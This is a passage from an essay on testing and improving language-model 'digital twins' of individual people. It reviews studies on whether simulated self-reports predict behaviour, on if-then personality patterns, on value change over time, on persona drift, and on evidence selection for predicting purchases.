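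*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on four tasks to see when a model's answers about itself predict its behaviour. The tasks measured how honestly the model stated its confidence, whether it went along with others, how much risk it took in a card game, and whether it associated groups with stereotypes. Some of the questions about itself followed the theory of planned behaviour and asked about the exact act, such as turning over cards carefully in this game. Others came from a standard test of five broad personality traits. The researchers ran each model under 54 conditions, varying the instructions and the randomness of its replies, and calculated the correlation between answers and behaviour across those conditions.

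When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour in the first three tasks with an average correlation of 0.40. The personality traits had correlations of 0.07 at most. People's specific attitudes predict their behaviour about as well as the models' specific answers did, so it would be easy to conclude that models have a human-sized gap. The results from separate conversations make that doubtful:

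| Task | Answers and behaviour, same conversation | Answers and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one conversation and the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Going along with others | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive link overall between what they said and what they did once the conversations were separate. When it came to going along with others, the link disappeared. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that asking a model to evaluate a policy tends to make it adopt the policy while the question is still in the conversation. By contrast, the models' stereotyped associations hardly changed between conversations, but the more firmly the models stated that they intended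 to avoid bias, the more stereotyped their associations were.

The researchers also gave the models 30 invented characters to play. Playing them made the models' answers about themselves more consistent across conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations. It did not restore the link between answers and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lost it, and for honesty it weakened the link from 0.53 to 0.38. *The Personality Illusion*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers, also found that characters changed what models reported about themselves but had little or inconsistent effect on what they did.

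*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) examines whether the mismatch arises because human personality tests ask language models about the wrong things. It uses 300 new questions about habits particular to these models, such as refusing harmless requests. The models' answers still failed to predict their behaviour, except for how wordy they were.

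None of these characters was a real person, so the results illustrate how a test of a twin can go wrong, not how a twin built from two hours of interviews would behave. A twin's words and deeds should come from separate conversations, so that it can't just follow its previous answer. Even then, a twin's prompt usually contains many of the person's own statements. If Dana's claim about dinner calls is in the transcript, the twin may both repeat it and act on it. A builder can remove the claim, rerun the dinner scenario, and see whether the twin's behaviour changes.

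### Characters in the trust game

Researchers can also test whether a simulated character behaves as the model predicts such a character would. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, created 50 characters with details such as age, work and political views, plus randomly assigned personality traits. Three models played each character as the first player in the trust game, with $10 to send or keep.

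The researchers separately asked each model for its predictions. In one version, the model ranked groups, such as age groups, by how much they trust other people, without being given any information about the game. In another, it made the same ranking after being given the rules. In a third, it estimated the average amount each group would send and how much the amounts would vary.

The researchers then checked whether the groups were in the expected order, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The median correlation across nine characteristics ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the question. Explaining the game did not help overall. These correlations are crude, since a characteristic with only two groups, such as citizenship, can score only 1 or −1. When the models estimated dollars, they also greatly exaggerated how much the characteristics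 mattered. The share of variation explained by openness to experience was about 55 percentage points higher in their estimates than in actual play.

Next, the researchers put a belief into the characters' prompts. When this was the model's own ranking, the correlation between that ranking and play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama model and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller, but fell from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma 2. Imposing a different belief worked badly. When the researchers told the characters to follow a slightly altered version of their model's ranking, which still had a correlation of 0.80 with the original, the correlation between the imposed ranking and play was 0.30 for the larger Llama model, −0.14 for the smaller and 0.08 for Gemma 2. With a heavily altered ranking, the correlations were 0.20, 0.40 and 0.14.

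These results suggest that a twin may not act on a line added to its prompt to create a gap between words and deeds, such as "Dana often gives in to clients despite her plans". The models tested are from 2024 and small by current standards, and Mannekote and colleagues expect that models trained to reason at length might do better. A builder can easily repeat their test with a newer model before making a thousand twins.

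They also had the models forecast a character's moves over six rounds against a partner who always returned the same sum. For most combinations of model and partner, the forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they went. People's forecasts of their own behaviour may well do the same. The study had no human players, so it can show when a character contradicts the model's expectations, but not whether a real person would have done so too.

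*Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) used a similar design to study conversations. It first surveyed agents on their preferences and openness to persuasion, then paired them to talk. Pairs with opposed preferences and little openness should have disagreed, but they tended to agree. Someone who read only the conversations would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

### Values on a questionnaire and in a dilemma

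*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten language models with 47 Americans on the same two tasks. The first was a questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten values, in which participants and models rated how much they resembled the people in 40 short descriptions. The second used dilemmas from Reddit posts by people seeking advice about matters such as jobs, money and family. Each dilemma offered four actions, each expressing a different value. For instance, a separated mother whose son was about to meet his father's new partner could insist on being consulted or propose a meeting to revisit their agreement.

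The researchers scored how often choices in the dilemmas favored each value and compared this with the questionnaire answers. The correlation was 0.41 for people and 0.32 for the models. At first glance, the gap between answers and choices is only slightly larger for the models than for people.

That reading goes too far, because the figures appear to compare average profiles across the ten values, not each person's answers with their own decisions. With only ten points, a correlation of 0.41 is compatible with anything from about −0.30 to 0.83, so the difference between people and models means very little. Some of the gap between people's stated values and their choices may also be noise. When the researchers repeated five dilemmas with the options in a new order, people chose the same action 69.4% of the time. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so the choices had no real consequences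 and the study compares two kinds of statement, one general and one about a specific situation.

The ten models also made nearly identical decisions. Their profiles in the dilemmas correlated with one another at 0.99 or more, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models' profiles also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average human profile, so they closely matched the average person but showed almost none of the differences between people. The models answered as themselves, and the researchers did not build twins of the 47 participants. A further study could build these twins from the participants' questionnaires and test whether each one departs from its stated values in the same dilemmas as its person.

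In another part of the study, four models had to pick the action that best expressed a given value, and were right in 88.7% of cases. When they had to act as a person who strongly held that value, they picked that action less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest average drop, at 3.9 points. Huang and colleagues treat this as a failure to play the role. It may be one, but people who strongly hold a value don't always act on it either. Without data on such people, nobody can say whether 89% or 85% is more realistic, and both may be far too high.

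### Privacy in surveys and in practice

Privacy is a good subject for testing whether simulated words and deeds diverge, since many people say they care about it and then give their data away. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, collected 30 tests from 15 published studies of real people. Four tests concern attitudes, such as how worried people are about data collection. Eleven concern behaviour, such as whether people disclose more on a casual-looking website than on a professional one. The other 15 concern coherence, by which the researchers mean relationships such as the correlation between two questionnaires.

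They ran the tests with 12 models and scored the simulated populations from 0 to 100. The models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64. With demographics alone, scores averaged 66 on attitude tests, 59 on coherence tests and 56 on behaviour tests.

The behaviour scores are worse than they look. The researchers divide the rate of the behaviour in one condition by the rate in the other. A ratio of 1, which means the change in conditions had no effect on the simulated people, already scores 50. Larger ratios score higher, whether or not real people showed them. If real people disclosed 1.4 times as often on the casual website, a simulation with exactly that ratio would score 54, while one with a ratio of 5 would score 67. The attitude tests use a different formula, so the ten-point difference between 66 and 56 doesn't measure the gap either.

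The effects of the prompts are more informative. In some tests, Li and colleagues told the models to weigh convenience, effort and risk as people do in everyday life. Across four models, this raised the behaviour scores by about 3 points but lowered the attitude scores by about 2. One simulated person who had given 5 out of 5 to a statement about being extremely motivated to keep accounts safe gave it a 3 under the new instructions, because convenience mattered too. Real people tend to give the more idealistic answer to the survey and make the compromise later.

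Descriptions of the characters had a similar effect. Those written for a specific test gave the best behaviour scores on average and by far the worst attitude scores. With one such description, all 100 simulated people gave false information to a website without a visible privacy policy, but only 21 did when the site had one. Characters with a general description of their privacy views gave false information almost every time, with or without a visible policy.

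Each prompt seems to shift words and deeds in the same direction, but reproducing the human gap requires them to differ. A builder could use an idealistic prompt for surveys and a practical one for behaviour, and might get both totals about right. But the gap would come from the builder's choice of prompts, and every simulated person might have a similar one. These tests would not reveal the problem, because the attitudes and the behaviours come from different studies of different people, so even a perfect score on all 30 would provide no data for the joint table.

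### Telling a human gap from noise

When a twin of one of the charity's 100 people says it will donate and then doesn't, the gap could reflect something about the person, or the model might have answered differently on another try. The simplest check is to run the twins again, with their words and deeds in fresh conversations each time. If the twins donate at random, 24 of the 80 that said yes will donate on each run, but only about 7 will donate both times. If the gap comes from something stable in the twins, mostly the same ones will donate each time.

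As well as repeating the same prompt, a builder should vary the wording, the order of the options and what comes before the choice, while keeping anything that would matter to the person the same. Twins as steady as Stanford's will nearly always repeat their answer to the same prompt, which may hide how easily a change of context would alter their behaviour. In the study by Kocielnik and colleagues, one model's tendency to go along with others when the questionnaire was in view had a correlation of −0.96 with the same tendency when it wasn't, so where the model conformed more in one condition, it tended to conform less in the other.

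The joint table of words and deeds can also help show whether the twins' divergence is random error. Suppose the twins mean to act on their words but fail to 20% of the time. Then 16 of the 80 who said yes won't donate, and 4 of the 20 who said no will, so the same share of each group departs from its word. Among the people, the share was 65% of those who said yes and 10% of those who said no. Studies of real intentions usually find a similar imbalance, so if the shares are equal in a simulation, its twins are probably making random errors where the people had reasons for diverging.

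People are noisy as well, and this affects what counts as a match. If random variation is the only other influence, the correlation a researcher observes between words and deeds is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of words × reliability of deeds)

If the true correlation between people's words and deeds is 0.6, and the reliabilities are 0.8 for their answers and 0.5 for a single act, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.38. Twins that never vary but have each person's true tendencies would show 0.6. If very stable twins show 0.38, they match people's observed correlation, but their words and deeds are too weakly linked. A builder therefore needs to measure people twice and compare the correlations before and after correcting for noise.

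A stable, lopsided gap between a twin's words and deeds can still come from the model's stereotypes. The model might have every low-income twin promise to donate and then keep the money. To check for this, the builder can compare each person with their own twin and with someone else's. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, the Columbia mega-study, made this comparison for written answers. On a measure of language similarity, people scored 0.19 with their own twin and 0.18 with a random one. The difference was statistically reliable, but so small that most of the resemblance was not specific to the individual.

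For the charity, the builder should swap twins only among people who gave the same survey answer, so that the comparison doesn't reward matching words. If all the twins' words are right and the joint table is perfect, about 60 of the 100 people will still have a twin in the right cell after this swap. If 62 people match their own twins, the simulation reproduces the population's gap between words and deeds but gives almost no information about which people have that gap. If 85 match, the twins can identify many of the people who will say yes and keep their $20.

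## Testing the simulation in new situations and over time

Next year Dana's firm might appoint a director who expects everyone to answer calls at night. A twin built today may match what Dana currently says and does, including how she handles calls at dinner, and still be wrong about how she would react to that director. Her lived values guide both her current habits and her reactions to new situations, so a builder also has to test the twin on new situations and on changes in Dana over time.

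### If–then patterns

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists looked for consistency in people's behaviour across situations and found mostly low correlations. A common response was to average each person's behaviour over many situations, which does reveal stable differences between people. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, accept this but argue that people also differ stably in when they do something, as well as how often, and that averaging discards this information. For example, a child may shout when an adult tells him off but not when another child teases him, and this pattern may last all summer.

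Their main evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for 167 hours on average and recorded what the child did in five situations: when another child teased them or made a friendly approach, and when an adult praised them, warned them or excluded them from an activity. For each situation, the researchers measured how far each child's behavior was above or below the camp average, which removed the effect of situations that make nearly everybody more aggressive. They then divided the observations into two sets and correlated each child's pattern in one set with their pattern in the other.

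These correlations would have averaged zero if the remaining variation had been random, but they averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly or helpful talk. Child 9 was far more aggressive than the other children after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly and reacted to warnings much like everyone else.

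The correlations are modest, and each pattern has only five points, so the result for any single child is rough. Research on adults in everyday life suggests similarly moderate stability. But these patterns can matter a great deal when circumstances change. Suppose Tom and Ines each get as many evening work calls from clients as from their managers. Tom answers 80% of the calls from clients and 20% of those from his manager, and Ines does the opposite, so both answer half overall. If they move to a job where nine calls in ten come from clients, Tom will answer 74% and Ines 26%. Twins that had learned only their averages would predict 50% for both.

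A builder can test for this much as the camp researchers did. The builder puts the person and the twin through the same situations, subtracts the average response to each situation, and correlates what is left. The benchmark is how consistent the person's own responses are from one occasion to another. The test needs situations that differ in ways people care about. Mischel and Shoda describe how researchers found such situations by recording children and staff talking about other children and noting the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". For Dana, "a call from a client in trouble" is probably a better description of a situation than "Thursday evening".

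People may have such patterns in mind when they call themselves consistent. In a study of 63 college students, those who thought they were consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the rest. But their if–then patterns had a stability of nearly .5, compared with almost zero for students who saw themselves as inconsistent. If Dana tells an interviewer that she is reliable, it would help to ask her in which situations.

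### Predicting a change of mind

In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict how a particular person would react to new facts. They surveyed 54 people about universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what owners may build where), and had a chatbot interview them about their reasons. Of the 1,742 test questions, 356 were about what a person currently believed, and the other 1,386 were about how the person's opinion, or the weight they gave to their reasons, would change in a new scenario. In one scenario, the camera operators kept footage for only two days and looked at it only after a problem.

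| | Current beliefs | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everybody | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| Best model or system | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| Participants two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Share of the distance from the top row to the participants' own consistency | 62% | 38% |

The models were clearly weaker on new scenarios, even though the scoring there was lenient. An answer counted as correct if it was within one point on a five-point scale or two points on a ten-point scale. The figures for the participants' consistency are uncertain because they come from only 13 people. The results also cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

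Longer interviews did not reliably improve predictions. Using the full interview instead of only the first five questions and answers raised accuracy on current beliefs by about five points, which could be chance, and changed accuracy on new scenarios by no more than one point. In a smaller experiment with one model, replacing everything after the first seven answers about surveillance with talk about the weather did not make predictions worse. Removing those seven answers made predictions much worse, so a few answers evidently contained most of what the model could use.

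The topic of the interview also mattered. On new scenarios, GPT-4o was right 63.1% of the time with the person's own answers on the same topic, 44.6% with their answers on a different topic, 39.8% with demographics alone, and 39.3% with another person's answers. Part of the drop from changing topics may be unavoidable, since someone's reasons for disliking cameras may have little to do with housing, and nobody tested how well the participants' friends would have done. Still, very little carried over between topics, although people building twins hope that a person's values will.

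The models were particularly poor at predicting whether a person's opinion would change at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o got this right in 49.4% of cases, compared with 80% for the participants who took the retest. When there was a change, it got the direction right 88.9% of the time. Li and colleagues found that the models' typical error was to predict no change. A twin of Dana with this fault might correctly predict that a demanding director would generally make her less loyal to the firm, but wrongly predict that a particular one would leave her loyalty unchanged. The study used only self-reports about imagined changes, so it can't show how people would react to a real camera in their street.

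### How stable values are

A person with the same values may react differently in a new scenario because the facts are different. Over a year or a decade, their values may also change. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* lists three causes of value change that Schwartz proposed: events that affect a whole society (such as a war or pandemic), the physical decline that comes with age, and life events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement.

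People's value ratings are fairly stable, but far from fixed. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* uses German surveys that asked the same people repeatedly between 1990 and 2016. The correlations between one wave and the next were mostly about .50 at the start, when the participants were 21 on average. By the end, they were between .64 and .72 for the three groups of values whose figures were clearest. At .50, about two in three people who are above average in one wave are still above average in the next, and at .70 about three in four are. Some of this movement is ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found that, over three years, people kept their rank on values nearly as well as on personality traits.

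Life events seem to account for some of the change in people's values. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009) found that people who had been through more life-changing events changed their values more, and that age predicted little once the researchers had taken events into account. It also found that when one value became more important to someone, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting ones fell. In Schwartz's scheme, achievement conflicts with benevolence, so if a year of leading a team makes achievement more important to Dana, her rating of benevolence will probably fall a little. A builder can check whether simulated changes follow the same pattern. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* followed 10,860 people for 11 years and found that individuals' values kept changing until late adulthood.

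People seem to expect less change than this. In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published six studies of more than 19,000 people. They asked some people how much they had changed in the past ten years and others how much they would change in the next ten. People of a given age predicted less change in their personality, values and tastes than people ten years older remembered. Participants would also pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see a concert now by the band that was their favourite ten years ago. The researchers called this the end of history illusion.

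Critics have two good reasons to doubt how large the illusion is. The first is that memory may exaggerate past change, because people like to think they have grown. Remembered changes in personality were about as large as those in a panel study that had measured people twice, but the researchers did not check values this way. The second reason is statistical. If Dana's rating of achievement is equally likely to rise or fall by one point, her best single prediction is that it will stay the same, even though she is certain to change. This objection doesn't apply when people are asked only whether their favourite food, music or hobby will be different, and the research found that they underestimated change there too. It would still be unwise to build a twin that relies only on Dana's own prediction of who she will be in ten years.

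### Experiences that change what people value

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences pose a more fundamental difficulty than biased forecasting. These experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about most. Paul's main example is having a first child. Under the usual theory of rational choice, people should work out how good or bad each outcome would be for them, multiply that by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. Someone who has never had a child doesn't know what having one would be like for them, so they can't put a value on that outcome. And if parenthood will change their preferences, they also need to know whether to judge it by their present preferences or their later ones.

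If Paul is right, a longer interview won't solve the problem, because the person doesn't have the information either. A twin built from today's answers can perfectly reproduce someone's guess about parenthood without containing any information about how they will feel as a parent. Lewis's test, based on what a person would value after imagining something as fully as possible, would fail for the same reason. Dana's promotion is a milder case, because she has some relevant experience from staying in hotels and managing projects.

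The natural reply is that other people's experience is evidence. Millions of people have had children or taken jobs that involve travel, and researchers can measure how people like Dana changed when they did. Paul answers that an average doesn't tell you how you in particular will respond, and that people who decide by statistics alone give up making the choice from their own point of view. The second point is a serious worry for Dana, but it isn't an objection to a forecast. As for the first, researchers can measure how well an average predicts individual responses. The average is a good guide if nine in ten people in Dana's position come to enjoy the job, but it is nearly useless if half love it and half hate it.

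Language models so far use this evidence badly, though they have presumably learned from many people's accounts of such events. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Personas Grow?*, had 11 models play 100 invented characters who filled in a personality questionnaire, reflected on a life event, and filled in the questionnaire again. In studies of people, conscientiousness tends to fall after retirement, but every model mostly made the retired characters more conscientious. The models did better with promotion, but across all events only 11% to 16% of the changes were of a typical human size and in the right direction. The characters also reacted too much alike, with changes that varied about a third or a quarter as much as the study's rough human benchmark. In a further test of eight models, changes in personality scores correlated at most .105 with changes in the characters' decisions.

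In *PTCBENCH* (2026), by contrast, the simulated changes were too large, often ten times the size of the human ones. The two studies used different questionnaires and software, so a builder can't tell from them whether a particular twin will react too weakly or too strongly. Both studies measured personality traits, and did so immediately after the simulated event, whereas people take months or years to adjust to a real one.

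Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes a more gradual way people come to value something. In one example, a student takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music more than she does now. She may need the prospect of a good grade to sit through the concerts, but she knows her present reasons are inadequate and expects to understand better ones later. On this account, she is working towards a value rather than waiting for an experience to change her. Many prospective parents do something similar for years before a child arrives.

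Suppose Dana rates "helping junior colleagues develop" at 3 out of 5. She finds mentoring tedious, but she has started giving up her Thursday lunches for it and asks a more experienced colleague how to do it well. A twin built from her ratings would probably predict that she will drop the lunches in a busy month. If she is an aspirant in Callard's sense, her efforts are better evidence of what she will care about next year than her rating is. But efforts often fail, and she may only want to look like a good manager. A single interview can hardly distinguish these possibilities, but observing her several times over a few months could, especially if this includes what she does when nobody else would know.

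### Changes that come from the model

A builder could try to avoid the wait by simulating a year of Dana's life, but the simulated Dana may change for reasons unrelated to the real one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the original prompt had less influence as the conversation grew longer. In *ContextEcho* (2026), some models' own manner as assistants drifted during long coding sessions, and condensing the earlier conversation did not reliably restore it.

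Some apparent drift is an error that was present from the start. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), simulated people discussed questions from an international survey of values. They often failed to express their assigned values from the start, and then changed comparatively little. The scores came from another language model, which agreed only moderately with human judges, but every model in the study showed the same pattern. A builder should therefore check that a simulated person expresses the right values before measuring drift. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) does this by asking a character questions such as "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" before a conversation begins, then repeating them later and measuring how far the meaning of the answers has moved. If the simulation covers a year, the answers shouldn't necessarily stay the same, because the real person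 may have changed too.

*MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to find the cause of a change. Its 25 characters, all played by Claude Haiku 4.5, lived in a desert where water was scarce. From time to time they could reread their original profile, look through their memories and rewrite their description of themselves, including the moral limits they would observe. Across nine runs they added 111 limits, 27 of them about not deceiving themselves. One character wrote, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." Some ruthless characters also added rules that protected others.

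This could be moral growth under hardship, but the model's training may also push it towards decent behaviour, and showing a character its old and new profiles side by side may suggest that it ought to have changed. Ng and colleagues say that they can't separate these explanations without further controls, such as a run with no assigned character. The number of characters that rewrote their profiles also depended on how many memories the researchers required to trigger a review. In shorter runs, five of the 25 did so at the lowest threshold, two at a higher one and one at the highest. A new profile doesn't necessarily mean new behaviour, since one character rewrote his five times in a single run without ever completing a trade.

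Before attributing a simulated change to an event, a builder should run the same twin for the same length of time without the event. In the study of life events, characters' scores moved by 0.03 to 0.08 points on a five-point scale when nothing had happened to them, and by 0.10 to 0.24 points when they had reflected on an event. The event clearly affected the model, but testing whether it would affect a person in the same way requires data from people.

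### Following people for a year

A one-year test could include 300 employees, some of whom are about to be offered a job with more travel. It would work like this:

1. At the start, measure each person's values, their if–then patterns and some real choices, such as the lowest payment for which they will work a Friday evening. Repeat the measures two weeks later to see how much the answers vary without any lasting change.

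2. Build the twins and freeze them. Keep the exact model and prompt, and store the predictions straight away, because the company that runs the model may withdraw it within the year.

3. Have each twin predict its person's values and choices in a year's time under several conditions: if they take the new job, if they turn it down, and if they never get an offer. Ask the people for the same forecasts.

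4. During the year, record what happens to everyone and repeat a few of the measures every three months. Several readings help to distinguish a lasting change from a ranking that flips back after each tempting moment, as it does with present bias.

5. After twelve months, repeat all the original measures. Try hard to reach people who have left the firm or had a difficult year, since those who drop out may be the ones who changed most.

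A twin can look better than it is if it is tested only on people's ratings and not on how those ratings change. Suppose people's ratings of achievement correlate at .85 over two weeks and .70 over a year. A twin that predicted everyone's ratings after a year by repeating their starting ratings would correlate at .70 with the actual ratings, without having predicted any of the changes.

To score changes, the builder subtracts each person's starting rating from their final one, does the same with the twin's predictions, and correlates the two sets of differences. Much of the observed change will be noise. If the ratings are equally spread out at both times, the share that reflects real change is

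reliability of change = (two-week correlation − one-year correlation) / (1 − one-year correlation)

The reliability of the change scores here is (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.50. Even if a twin predicted every real change perfectly, its predictions would have a correlation of only √0.50, or about 0.71, with the observed changes.

A low positive score can also be misleading. People who give unusually high ratings at the start tend to give lower ones later, partly because their first answers were high by chance. A rule that uses only people's first ratings and predicts that everyone will move towards the average would have a correlation of √((1 − 0.70)/2), or about 0.39, with the observed changes. A twin that scores 0.35 has done worse than this rule. The fairest test compares twins' predictions among people who started with the same rating.

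The builder should also compare the twins' predictions with the average change among other people who went through the same event. This tests the reply to Paul. If the average predicts as well as the twins do, other people's experience is useful but the twins add nothing about the individual. People who accept the job will already differ from those who refuse it, so the builder should compare people with similar starting measures, or find a firm that assigns such posts by lot.

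Extra copies of each twin can show where a prediction went wrong. After the year, one copy gets the facts of what happened, such as that Dana took the job in March and her manager left in June, but nothing about how she felt or what she chose. If this copy predicts her well and the original didn't, the original mispredicted the events, not her reactions to them. Another copy gets the facts of somebody else's year, and a third gets the same amount of unrelated text. These two show how much the model's answers change regardless of what happened to Dana.

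Existing panel studies can provide a quicker version of the test. *Synthetic Personalities* points out that they record the same people's values, opinions and behaviour for years, together with the events in their lives. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, used 15 waves of a British panel and gave each simulated person the events from the real person's life. The changes in simulated answers between waves were then closer to the real changes than when the models had only a fixed profile. But the researchers compared the overall distribution of changes, so the result doesn't show whether each simulation changed as its own person did. Comparing each simulation with its person in the same data could show that.

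Old data also carries a risk of hindsight that data from a new year avoids. Zhang and Ma tested twins on an American study that surveyed people 16 times between April 2020 and January 2021. A model trained later will have learned from text about how the pandemic developed, so its predictions for the autumn of 2020 may rely on knowledge that nobody had in the spring.

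## Improving a simulation that fails on choices

Suppose Dana's firm tests its employees' twins on real job offers, and the twins predict choices no better than age and job title do. The easiest fix is to change what goes into the prompt, because that needs no new data. If that fails, the builder can ask people better questions, add records of what they did, train the model on human choices, or correct its predictions statistically. Every attempt needs a fresh set of choices for the final test, because someone who tries 20 prompts on the same 50 choices will probably find one that does well by luck.

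### Choosing evidence for the decision

A twin's prompt often contains everything the builder knows about the person. In Twin-2K-500, that includes answers to more than 500 questions, most of which have no bearing on whether the person would buy a given product, such as a box of fruit juice for $9.43. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) looked for the answers that are relevant to purchases. They used 40 questions from the dataset that each describe a product, give its price and ask whether the person would buy it.

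A language model read the purchase questions, without people's answers, and proposed six traits that might matter. For each person, it then found the other survey answers relevant to each trait. The researchers ran the twins with and without this evidence and kept a trait only if it made the predictions more accurate. The two traits they kept were restraint in spending, based on four survey questions, and a taste for distinctive brands, based on three. They gave the twin a written rule for when to use each one. For example, a dislike of common brands counted only when the product was clearly mainstream.

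Deng and colleagues developed all this on 20 people and 20 products, then tested it unchanged on 30 other people and 20 other products. Participants had answered the purchase questions twice. When the twins were given seven survey answers instead of the full record, their accuracy rose from 57.3% to 62.3% on the first set of answers and from 55.8% to 62.6% on the second. Three other models that read the full record did not do detectably better than the small model with seven answers.

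That is a real gain, but participants matched their own earlier answers 85% of the time, and a simpler method also did better than the twins. The researchers trained a decision tree, a short chain of yes-or-no rules, on the answers of the same 20 people. Given the seven survey answers and the features of each product, it was right 65.8% of the time on the second set. Shuffling the survey answers among people changed none of its predictions, so it beat the twins using only the product features. Another tree, which received the two traits as scores, was right 68.5% of the time, compared with 65.2% when the people were shuffled, so knowing the person added about three percentage points.

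In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, the same team (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) organised the whole record instead of cutting it down. They had a model write three profiles of each person, covering their background and beliefs, how they make decisions, and what they value, including their budget and their attitudes to risk and delay. For 100 people, these profiles raised accuracy by 1.27 points with one model and 1.19 with another, compared with the full record. Most of the gain came from the profile of what people value. For the decision-making profile, the team instructed the model to look for conflicts between people's attitudes and their choices, adding that "The gap is the signal", but this profile brought no detectable overall gain.

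The average also combines gains and losses. Adding the values profile to the other two improved accuracy on purchases by 3.4 and 2.6 points, but reduced it by about 7 and 11 points on two questions about sunk costs (whether people stick with something because they have already paid for it). Purchases made up a third of the scored items. When Ye and colleagues weighted the 17 tasks equally, the three profiles significantly outperformed the full record with only one of the two models.

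A builder should therefore choose the evidence separately for each kind of decision. For the promotion, Dana's twin needs the story of how she left a job when her father fell ill, but probably not her opinion of banks. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* similarly gives each twin separate sections on the product category and the brand, with a summary ahead of the raw answers. But a builder can select only from evidence that someone has collected, and both Chicago studies scored purchases that people only imagined.

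### Asking about decisions

A simulation that fails on choices often lacks evidence of how the person decides when two things they care about conflict. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) tested whether interviews provide that evidence. The researchers had a model predict people's answers to dilemmas with no correct answer, using different parts of their interview transcripts. They compared its predictions with those of a model that knew nothing about the person and with the most common answer among the other participants. They concluded that the interviews brought out traits relevant to the dilemmas but not the "policies" by which people decide them. An hour with Dana might establish that she is ambitious and devoted to her children, but not what she does when the two conflict.

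A more flexible interviewer may not be enough, and the questions themselves probably have to change. The same paper cites a comparison in which twins built from interviews by an AI that adapted its questions were no more accurate than twins built from fixed questionnaires.

One option is to force trade-offs. Market researchers do this with conjoint analysis, in which people choose between options that differ in several features, and the researcher infers from their choices how much they value each feature. Dana could choose between a job that pays $20,000 more with two nights of travel a week and one that pays $35,000 more with three. If she takes the first, avoiding the third night is worth more to her than the extra $15,000. The interviewer can then raise the second salary until she switches. A dozen such choices would give the twin an estimate of how much pay she would give up to avoid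 a night of travel, which her two fives can't provide, although the estimate would still come from imagined jobs.

An interviewer could also ask about sacrifices she has already made. For example, the last time work and family needed the same evening, what could she have done, what did she give up, and what would have changed her mind? These questions are harder to answer with a slogan, and she can check some of the details against her calendar. Questions about regret should also cover what she did next. If she was sorry to miss a school play and then blocked out the date of the next one, her regret is better evidence for the twin to use than if she missed that one too.

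Klingefjord and colleagues asked about meaningful choices in much this way in the interviews they used to draw up their values cards. There seems to be no published test of whether questions about sacrifices or regrets help twins predict real choices, so a builder should run one. The builder could give half of the participants an ordinary interview and the other half an interview of the same length about decisions, then test both groups of twins on the same real choices. The interviewer should mostly ask what happened and what the person noticed at the time, without repeatedly asking "why?". Even then, people may remember their sacrifices selectively.

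### Purchase records and product reviews

Records of behaviour avoid some of these problems because nobody has to remember or explain anything. *Large Behavior Model* (Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) used about 160,000 transactions by 1,500 customers of a retailer in Thailand. All three authors work for Amity AI, which has a commercial interest in such a model.

They used the transactions to write a profile of each customer, including price sensitivity, favourite kinds of product, repeat buying and use of promotions. They then trained a fairly small language model in three stages, first on prose descriptions of purchases, then on questions and answers about individual decisions, and finally by rewarding correct answers. For each prediction, the prompt contains the customer's profile and a few similar products from the catalogue.

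The researchers tested the model on shopping baskets they had held back. It had to predict whether a customer would buy a product, what they would add to a basket, and how they would respond to a discount. The best version averaged 88.7%, compared with 80.1% for GPT-5.5, a much larger general model. On one set of tests, it recognised 97.6% of the products that customers had not bought, compared with 75.5% for GPT-5.5.

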